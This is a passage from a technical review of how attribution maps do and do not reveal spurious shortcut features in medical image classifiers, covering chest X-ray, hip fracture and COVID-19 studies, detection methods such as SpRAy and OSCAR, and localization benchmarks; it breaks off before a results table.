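The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored on the training hospitals, but its scores in Indiana were lower than with balanced data. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on only one (0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756). Combining the hospitals' data therefore did not clearly harm the network, but it made the internal score of 0.931 a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

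### Hip fracture and the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied a single health system, so differences between hospital systems could not explain their results. Their dataset had 23,602 hip X-rays, 3 per cent of which showed a fracture. It also recorded five patient variables, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 variables about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order. Image models predicted all 19 variables better than chance, and identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.78 for fracture.

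The team changed which patients without fractures were in the test set, so that they increasingly resembled the patients with fractures. The AUROC was 0.77 when these patients were chosen at random, and matching them by age and sex lowered it only to 0.76. It fell to 0.67 with matching by all five patient variables, and to 0.52, no better than guessing, with matching by the hospital variables as well, including the scanner. The team reported no attribution maps.

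This is strong evidence that the model hardly detected fractures, but it does not show that it relied on the scanner in particular, because the last step matched many variables at once. The design also made such a result more likely, because Badgeley and colleagues reduced each image to ten numbers that summarized its main variations, which probably removed most of the information about a thin fracture line. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. A hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, which first cropped the image to the hip joint and kept a much higher resolution, still had an AUROC of 0.99 after matching, although fewer variables were available for that check.

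If a model's score for hip fracture already reflects a recent fall, a radiologist who raises the probability again because of the fall counts the same evidence twice, and the combined estimate will be too high. An attribution map of the hip cannot show this, because the fall has no location in the image.

### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with a dataset that combined COVID-19 images from publications and websites with 112,120 NIH X-rays taken before the pandemic. Their second dataset took both COVID-19 and other X-rays from one region of Spain.

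DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on the second, losing about half of their advantage over guessing. For networks trained on the second dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.995 on new images from that dataset to 0.70 on the first. The first drop persisted with simpler models, and it remained in the Spanish data when the team counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

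The team computed maps with Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one COVID-19 image, only the diaphragm stood out.

On their own, these maps are weak evidence of a spurious feature. Expected Gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, which is large for a white marker on a dark background. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues showed that such methods can highlight a bright patch as strongly in a network that has no reason to rely on it as in one that does. DeGrave and colleagues checked their method by replacing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of pixels in 100 images, which changed the output more than replacing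 random pixels did. This shows that some of the highlighted pixels mattered, but it doesn't show that the markers were among them.

Editing the images provided much better evidence about the markers. The researchers swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to about one half. Only four of the random patches had a larger effect. In the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of nearly 99 per cent, so the marker was not the only feature the network used.

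The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative images look like positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed how the lungs looked, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the edited images to the opposite class.

External testing alone would not have revealed all the spurious features, because some are the same in both datasets. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with an AUROC above 0.94 even on the dataset not used in training. The remaining score of 0.76 may therefore still partly reflect spurious features.

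### When the feature lies on the anatomy

When a map highlights a spurious feature inside the chest, it doesn't look suspicious the way a highlighted corner does. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest X-rays, then ran four existing classifiers on the edited images. Adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others tested. In Ark+, a recent model trained on many datasets, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles.

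If a classifier predicts pneumonia because of a mass, a faithful pneumonia map highlights the mass. The map looks right because the mass is in the lung, where a radiologist expects to find pneumonia. However, not every increase in the experiment was an error. The generator often enlarged the heart when asked to add something else, and a classifier that then reported an enlarged heart would have been correct.

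A map can also highlight the expected organ and a spurious feature together. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, a blog post by Zech, shows a map for an enlarged heart with high values on the heart, the word "PORTABLE" and the laterality marker. A reader who stops checking after seeing the heart highlighted would miss the spurious features.

### When the feature covers the whole image

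Exposure and blur have no location, and neither does the general look of a scanner's images. Suppose a classifier uses only the average brightness of an image with $n$ pixels, so that its logit is

$$S(x) = \frac{w}{n}\sum_i x_i$$

The gradient is $w/n$ at every pixel, so the gradient map is uniform. Gradient times input gives $w x_i / n$, which is a rescaled copy of the X-ray. Bones and the heart are white on an X-ray, so they would stand out in the map. A classifier that detected an enlarged heart from exposure alone would therefore appear to rely on the heart.

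Blur produces a different illusion. One simple measure of sharpness along a row of pixels is the sum of $(x_i - x_{i+1})^2$, and its derivative at pixel $i$ is

$$2\,(2x_i - x_{i-1} - x_{i+1})$$

The attribution is zero where the shading is even and large at the edges of ribs and organs, so the map would outline the anatomy even though the classifier measures only sharpness. Both maps are faithful to the classifier but would mislead almost any reader.

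Such features exist in real data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast separate the COVID-19 images from the others in COVIDx, a public dataset. Three datasets assembled by medical professionals did not have this problem. Scanner type in the hip study is probably another such feature, as is the hospital in the pneumonia study, which could be identified from most regions of the image.

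### When the map shows where but not what

Several features can share a location. In one COVID-19 image, the map highlighted only the diaphragm, which has at least three possible explanations: the patient's position, the direction of the beam, or a shadow caused by disease. DeGrave and colleagues think differences in positioning and beam direction are likely, because radiologists do not routinely use the diaphragm to diagnose COVID-19. This is reasonable, but the map alone cannot confirm it.

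Shoulders tended to be higher in the COVID-19-positive images. To test whether the classifier used their position, researchers moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners. The log odds of COVID-19 rose from −11.24 to −4.77, and the map highlighted the shoulders only after the move. The classifier had responded to the shoulders' position, but a reader of the original map would have had no reason to suspect it.

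### When a few examples hide the pattern

Papers usually print a handful of maps. If a classifier's maps highlighted the marker in one image out of five, none of five random examples would show this about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that problems become clear only over many. The COVID-19 study therefore also counted how often maps highlighted a marker in 100 random images from each dataset.

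Selected examples can also exaggerate a feature's importance. The printed maps in the pneumonia study make the metal marker look decisive for recognizing the hospital, but the count over 100 images shows that most other regions would have been enough. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) observe that most analyses still examine one image at a time, and they propose ranking regions over a whole dataset instead.

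### An attention head that responds to text

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for spurious features inside a vision transformer instead of in its attribution maps. Each layer of the network has several attention heads, which weight the image patches and combine information from them accordingly. They checked all 144 heads of ViT-Base/16 for any that concentrated on a single patch. One head in the eighth layer placed 34.6 per cent of its attention on a patch of text in the corner of a chest X-ray. The highest value for any other head was 12.4 per cent.

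The researchers classed an image as affected if the head's average attention in the top left corner was more than twice that in the centre. By this measure, 123 of 200 images from a COVID-19 collection and 158 of 200 from the NIH were affected. Two other vision transformers had similar heads. To test whether the text in the corner was responsible, the researchers replaced the corner with texture from the surrounding image. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and hardly changed in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to something in the corner, most likely the text.

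A head's attention to text in an X-ray is not evidence that a diagnosis depends on the text. The network was trained on everyday photographs, not on X-rays with diagnoses, so the head cannot have learned that the text predicts disease. Attention weights are also not specific to a target class. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a classifier trained on chest X-rays, the predicted label changed in 4.9 per cent of the affected images and 5.2 per cent of the others. When they disabled three suspected heads, the label changed in 9.8 per cent of the affected images and 11.7 per cent of the others. A second classifier showed no specific effect either.

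Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, and that testing the outputs therefore cannot reveal the problem. The results fit equally well with a classifier that ignores the text. They also report that further training on X-rays may strengthen the behaviour, but the share of affected images rose only from 61.5 to 62.5 per cent, or two images out of 200, and the average ratio of corner to centre attention fell. They acknowledge that the 200 images used for training are few.

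The study measured only how erasing the text changed attention. Recording how it changes a trained classifier's diagnosis would show whether the classifier relies on the text, even if many heads carry the information. DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test by exchanging markers.

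## Whether a map can reveal a spurious feature nobody suspected

Swapping the laterality markers between two X-rays tests whether a classifier relies on them, but only someone who already suspects the markers would try it. A developer who receives a finished model may not suspect any particular feature, and may hope that attribution maps will reveal a spurious one. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested this on models with known faults. They concluded that maps can help confirm that a model relies on a visible feature the user already suspects, but do not reliably reveal an unexpected one.

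### Planting a spurious feature

The models sorted hand X-rays into five age groups by bone development, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The team linked one class in each set of images to an artificial feature, which was a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the hospital tag "MGH" to the hand X-rays in the pre-puberty class.

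To check that a model had learned to use the feature, they calculated a spurious score. Let $j$ be the class linked to the feature, $x$ an image without the feature, $x^+$ the same image with the feature added, and $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction. The score is

$$\Pr\big[\hat{y}(x^+) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big]$$

If a model assigns 100 untagged hand X-rays to other age groups and adding the tag moves 90 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. The team called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three features. Models that partly rely on a feature fall between these cut-offs, so the results apply to very strong reliance.

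### Maps of tagged and untagged hands

The researchers compared maps using SSIM. The table gives the average scores for hand X-rays with the tag as the planted feature.

| Measure | What it compares | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The spurious model's map of a tagged image and a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
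| Unknown signal ("cause for concern") | Both models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Both models' maps of a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the mask | The normal model's map of a tagged image and a mask of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A high known-signal score is good, because an ideal map of the spurious model would mark only the tag. All four methods scored at least 0.65. A user who suspects the tag can therefore check for it, as long as the images contain the tag and the maps explain the pre-puberty class.

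A high unknown-signal score is bad because it means that the two models' maps of ordinary images look alike, so nothing would alert the user. Guided backpropagation scored 0.75. The other methods scored below 0.4, so their maps did differ between the models, but Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps gave no sign of the tag. This is plausible, since a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture, but the score alone doesn't prove it. Two normal models trained with different random seeds would also produce somewhat different maps, and the team gives no score for such a pair, so it is unclear whether a score such as 0.37 is unusually low.

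High false-alarm scores are also bad, because the normal model ignored the tag and its maps of tagged images should look quite different from the spurious model's. For every method except guided backpropagation, the two models' maps were more alike on tagged images than on untagged ones, even though the models behave most differently on tagged images.

The normal model's maps also resembled the mask of the tag. Subtracting their similarity scores from the known-signal scores gives a rough idea of how much the resemblance depends on the model's use of the tag. The difference is only 0.09 for the gradient, and about 0.2 for integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps matched the mask better than the spurious model's (0.76 against 0.71). Areas blank in both the map and the mask may account for part of the resemblance. But the result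 fits the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which maps highlighted a conspicuous mark whether or not the mark had predicted the class.

All four methods failed on the blurred background, even when the analysis assumed that the user knew about it. Known-signal scores for the hand X-rays were between 0.13 and 0.21, and the highest score on any dataset was 0.35. These numbers are less certain because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference. Attribution methods can also miss sensitivity to geometric transformations, according to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025).

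### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two alternatives to maps. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images, such as "hospital tag". It detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them specifically, but not the blur. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate a problem.

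The other alternative ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, the spurious model's list contained more tagged training images, so a user could notice the pattern. But the user would first have to choose a tagged image to examine.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) presents a method that avoids this last requirement by mapping which pixels of a training image influenced a prediction on a test image. In its experiment, a network trained to distinguish sheep from cows had learned to rely on a red patch, so it misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM could not show the cause, because the patch was not in the test image. The new method traced the error to a training image of a sheep and highlighted the patch there. The user needs the training data and a misclassified image, but does not have to suspect the patch.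 However, a red patch is easy to see, and a blur might be as hard to recognize in a training image as in a test image.

### Two hundred people judge a model

Similarity scores don't show what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About a quarter were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features but didn't warn the other group. The table gives the median ratings.

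| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group rejected the spurious model without a warning. When participants were warned, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for.

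The ratings for SmoothGrad are slightly more encouraging than this conclusion. Among participants who received no warning, those who saw maps gave the spurious model a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The maps did not lower the rating of the normal model, so they seem to have made people hesitate about the spurious model specifically, although a neutral rating would not stop anyone from using it. Because the task involved dogs and few specialists took part, the study is also weak evidence of how radiologists would do.

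### A trained classifier in place of the person

A map may contain evidence of a spurious feature that people cannot see. To test for such evidence, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted feature, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to identify which kind of model had produced a single map, using maps from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

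The score has a basis in information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits is

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same distribution of maps and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The trained classifiers were usually not accurate enough for this formula to hold, so the team reports accuracy instead.

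The experiments used two collections of simple computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three planted features: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. The table gives the scores for integrated gradients.

| Dataset and planted feature | All images | Linked class, feature absent | Other classes, feature absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
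| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The classifier was almost always right on 3dshapes, even for images that lacked the feature and did not belong to the class linked to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that a person could have used.

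They also criticize the SSIM measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In one test, they invented an ideal method, whose maps marked exactly what each model used, and a useless one, whose maps were pure noise. The SSIM measures barely distinguished the two. The known-signal scores were 1.000 for the ideal method and 0.965 for the noise, and the unknown-signal scores were 0.991 and 0.996, respectively. The divergence score separated them clearly, at 0.82 for the ideal method and 0.51 for the noise.

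The two papers disagree mainly because they measure different things. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps look different and whether people notice. Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the maps contain any statistical trace of the difference, and they agree that people often cannot see it.

Their classifier learned from the maps of 140 models whose status the researchers already knew, and the planted feature was the same in training and testing. A developer with one suspicious model and no idea of the feature could not build such a training set. The normal models also learned from clean images, so the classifier may have recognized side effects of training on altered images instead of reliance on the feature. A fairer comparison would include models trained on images in which the feature appeared equally often in every class. The results show that maps contain usable information,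 but showing that they can reveal an unknown feature would require detecting one that was missing from the classifier's training data.

### Summaries of many maps

Pooling maps from a whole dataset can expose a pattern that is too rare or too faint to notice in a few examples. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) uses a segmentation model to label the parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark", and averages the attribution within each part. It then ranks the parts in every image and combines the ranks across the dataset in a segment attribution table. Because the table groups parts by name, it can track a watermark that appears in different corners of different images.

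Hinns and Martens tested the method on networks that distinguished horses from zebras. They added watermarks to varying shares of the zebra training images and computed maps for test images that all had a watermark. The watermark stood out in the tables once at least 15 per cent of the training zebras had it. Accuracy changed noticeably only at larger shares. At 25 per cent, the gap in accuracy between watermarked and clean test images was still only 3.6 percentage points, and it grew to 50 points as the share increased.

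Every network received the same watermarked test images, so the rise in the watermark's rank must come from the training rather than from how conspicuous the watermark is. A developer with only one network cannot compare networks this way and would see only that the watermark ranks high.

The method requires a name for the feature. Hinns and Martens themselves replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the list of twelve parts. The parts can also come from the segmentation model, but it might miss an unusual object, and it has no part to mark when the feature is a blur.

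Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, needs no names because it groups similar maps and leaves a person to work out what each group has in common. For two maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, it typically computes the similarity

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It links each map to its nearest neighbours, uses these links to describe every map with a few numbers, and looks for clusters. If a network recognizes some images by a watermark and the rest by the object itself, the maps should form two clusters. Hinns and Martens object that a watermark in four different corners would probably produce four clusters instead of one.

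In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, and the smallest groups, in which the usual link between the spurious feature and the class did not hold, had only ten. SpRAy worked well on artificial pictures of squares, where the spurious feature was background brightness. On photographs of faces, where the opacity of a watermark predicted whether the person was smiling, only six of the 30 images it placed in one of the small groups belonged there. It found no usable groups when the spurious feature was the person's gender.

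Even these results depended on the researchers knowing which feature they were looking for. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't know the feature could have obtained the same groups.

Two of the failures nevertheless come closest to a real discovery. In a set of tissue images, SpRAy grouped the maps by a black bar that covered part of some pictures. The researchers had not planted the bar, and by chance it appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In a set of faces, the maps formed groups by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treat both as distractions from the feature they wanted to find, but a developer looking for unknown features would want to know about them. The study did not test whether the networks' predictions depended on the bar or the background, so both still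 need checking. A simple next step would be to edit out the bar and run the network again.

### Comparing maps across models

OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025, is for features that people cannot see or describe. A network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although doctors generally cannot say which features reveal it. OSCAR compares three models:

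- the test model, which the user wants to check
- a baseline model, trained on the same task with data balanced by the suspected attribute, such as sex
- an attribute model, trained to predict that attribute from the images

The method divides every map into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and takes the median rank of each region over all test images. This gives one ranking per model. If the test model relies on signs of the patient's sex, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's more than their shared resemblance to the baseline can explain. The partial correlation measures this:

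$$\rho_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{TB}^2)(1 - \rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

where $T$, $A$ and $B$ stand for the test, attribute and baseline models. Suppose the baseline's ranking correlates at 0.5 with the test model's and at 0.4 with the attribute model's. If the test and attribute models correlate at 0.2, the baseline explains all of it and the partial correlation is zero. If they correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.76.

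Achara and colleagues created strongly biased test models. In their chest X-rays, for instance, fluid around the lungs coincided with the patient's sex in 99.5 per cent of the training images. The partial correlations were 0.76 to 0.92 for the chest X-rays, 0.85 to 0.97 for photographs in which hair colour coincided with gender, and 0.89 for brain scans. As the team made the training data more balanced, the correlation moved towards zero for the chest X-rays and became negative for the photographs.

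A common alternative is to check whether a simple classifier can predict the patient's sex from the network's internal features. This would not have revealed the bias. For one chest X-ray network, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92 on the biased version and 0.91 on the balanced one, so both versions encoded the patient's sex, but the biased version had a much lower accuracy on its worst group of patients.

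OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the correlation. In the photographs, these were mostly in the lower face, while in the chest X-rays they were spread widely. A user can thus learn where a feature lies without knowing what it looks like. But the user must already suspect the attribute, have labels for it, and have enough data to train a balanced baseline. The same region must also show roughly the same part of the body in every image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), which looks for several spurious features at once, also starts from known attributes.

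The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. A model trained on data in which fluid and sex coincide 99.5 per cent of the time has almost the same task as the attribute model, so similar maps are expected. The significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores, particularly in the coarse Grad-CAM maps used here, so the test probably overstates how unlikely a high correlation is by chance. The results for more balanced data are better evidence, because the correlation fell as the bias did.

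### Editing the X-ray

RoentMod, the X-ray editor by Cooke and colleagues, does not use attribution maps. As in the experiment described earlier, the user adds a disease to a normal image and checks how a classifier's predictions change.

The editor combines RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays from text, with a technique for editing existing images. A radiologist and a radiology resident each judged 400 edited images and found 93 per cent realistic. Six of the eight requested diseases appeared in 89 to 99 per cent of the images that should have shown them. Emphysema appeared in only 76 per cent and lung nodules in 70 per cent, so the team left both out of the classifier tests. The radiologist and resident saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which may have made their judgements too favourable.

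It is hard to know what the edit changed in such a test. An enlarged heart appeared without being requested in 35 to 50 per cent of the images for most diseases, and in 92 per cent of those with fluid in the lungs, where doctors would often expect it. The generator may also leave traces that a classifier can detect but people cannot see. Running images through the editor without requesting any disease would show how much of the effect comes from these traces.

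The user needs a list of diseases that the generator can draw, but doesn't have to guess which pairs the classifier confuses, because the test covers every pair. The test can therefore reveal an unexpected link between two diseases on the list. It would not reveal that the classifier relies on a hospital tag or a scanner's contrast unless someone thought to edit those too.

### Correcting the model afterwards

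Finding a spurious feature is more useful if the developer can then stop the model from relying on it. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to do so:

- **DFR** retrains the last layer on a small balanced set.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight to groups of images on which the model does badly.
- **P-ClArC** removes the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the feature.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the model with a penalty for responding to that direction.
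- **CFKD** edits images until the prediction changes, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed as well. If it has not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

Every method except CFKD requires labels showing which images contain the feature. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and feature, for one version of each dataset. Where a cell has two numbers, the first was obtained with the true feature labels and the second with labels from SpRAy.

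| Dataset and spurious feature | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces, watermark opacity | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Breast cancer tissue, colour cast | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |
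| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |

With true labels, CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of nine settings, but it gave no improvement on the tissue images shown here. Labels from SpRAy usually made the other methods less effective, and for follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels left the model worse than before. The cases where SpRAy labels didn't make a method less effective may be due to chance, because most of the validation sets had only two images in each of the smallest groups, too few to choose the best settings reliably.

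CFKD's advantage also depends on its expert. The experiments used a second network trained on balanced data instead of a person, which a developer with a biased dataset would not have. A human expert could do this job without knowing the feature in advance, because they would only need to see that an edited face is still not smiling. Bender is one of the developers of CFKD, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

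Cooke and colleagues tried a similar remedy by adding RoentMod's edited X-rays to the training data of a new classifier. Its AUROC rose by 3 to 19 per cent in internal tests, and by 1 to 11 per cent for five of six diseases on X-rays from other sources. The classifier relied much less on one disease as a sign of another. However, it tended to underestimate a disease when a second one was present, because each edited image had only one disease added.

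## Whether maps locate disease and flag errors in hospital use

A classifier can enter hospital use while still relying on a spurious feature that its developers never found. Many chest X-ray products display a heatmap beside each finding, intended to show where the disease is and let a doctor notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. Researchers have compared such maps with radiologists' annotations for years, and in November 2026 a study tested whether the maps flag errors at hospitals new to the model.

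### Maps against a fixed guess

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) published an early benchmark, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Adebayo, who had led the 2018 work on sanity checks, was a co-author. The team trained Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 networks on two public chest X-ray datasets, one with outlines of collapsed lungs and the other with boxes around pneumonia, and computed saliency maps with eight methods.

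They treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel was diseased. At any cut-off, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the annotation, and recall is the share of the annotation that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect map and roughly equals the annotation's share of the image for a random map, so small regions give low scores.

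The table shows the results for Inception v3, which gave better maps than DenseNet-121. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores regions of the image instead of single pixels.

| Source of the location | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the annotations | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average annotation, the same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
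| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI located disease significantly better than the average annotation, a fixed guess that ignores the patient's X-ray. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation located pneumonia no better with a trained network than with a random one. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate disease train a network for that task.

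They also ran the weight randomization test, with a different threshold for each method. A method passed if the SSIM between its maps for the trained and the fully randomized network fell below the average SSIM between its maps of different patients. Guided backpropagation, which failed in 2018, passed on both datasets, while the gradient failed on the collapsed-lung dataset. The thresholds probably explain much of this. Guided backpropagation partly copies the image, and chest X-rays look alike, so its maps of different patients are likely to be similar and its threshold lenient. The gradient's threshold is strict because its maps are noisy and differ greatly between patients.

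Finally, the team compared maps from separately trained networks and found XRAI the most repeatable method. Its maps from two Inception v3 networks had an average SSIM of 0.643 for collapsed lungs and 0.836 for pneumonia, compared with 0.176 and 0.270 for SmoothGrad. But XRAI failed the weight randomization test on both datasets, and a map that depends little on the model will look the same after retraining. Low repeatability is also ambiguous, because two networks can reach the same accuracy with different features, and faithful maps should then differ.

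### Maps against radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, 2021) compared maps with human experts, a higher standard than a fixed guess. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection. A separate group of radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The team tested seven methods, and the best combination of method and model was Grad-CAM with an ensemble of 30 DenseNet-121 networks.

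One of the study's two measures was the hit rate, which is how often the map's highest point, or the radiologist's chosen point, fell inside the reference outline, as in the pointing game. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower than the radiologists'. It was significantly lower for seven findings and significantly higher for none. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9 per cent.

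Good classification did not guarantee good localization. The networks recognized support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's highest point lay on the device only 35.7 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM did worst on small, long or irregular findings. Its grid of 14 by 14 cells, stretched over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, is too coarse to outline a thin tube.

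On the other measure, overlap with the outline, Grad-CAM scored higher than the second group of radiologists for two findings, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (lung tissue without air). Radiologists often disagree about where such findings end, which lowers the human score used for comparison.

A poor hit rate does not show whether the model or the map failed. Saporta and colleagues point out that the model may have used the wrong region and the map may have shown this correctly, the model may have used the right region and the map may have misplaced it, or both may have failed. In the second case, a hospital could reject a sound model because of a bad map. A good hit rate is also ambiguous, because a chest drain can lie so close to the collapsed lung it treats that a map highlighting the drain counts as a hit.

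### A test at three sites

Even an imperfect map could be useful if it looked different when the model was wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on NIH chest X-rays, and tested both on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pairing of an image with one of up to 12 findings as a decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model.

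Each model flagged a finding when its predicted probability exceeded a threshold chosen on NIH data. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and site, so a way to spot the wrong ones would have been useful.

On 520 Stanford findings that radiologists had also marked, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.575 for DenseNet-121 and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. In Hanoi, where the annotations were boxes instead of outlines, the two models' rates were 0.327 and 0.224.

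To turn a map into a warning sign, the researchers measured how far it concentrates on the chest. They drew a region $R$ around each patient's lungs and heart and calculated the map's enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside } R}{\text{share of the image inside } R}$$

If the chest fills 60 per cent of the image and receives 90 per cent of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. A uniform map has an $E$ of 1. If doctors can spot errors by noticing attribution outside the chest, correct flags should have a higher $E$ than wrong ones.

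The alternative was the model's own confidence, measured by how far the log odds of a finding lay from the threshold. The researchers scored each warning sign by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. They also used half of the NIH test patients to build an error detector from confidence and the agreement between the predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image, and they measured the effect of adding $E$. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121.

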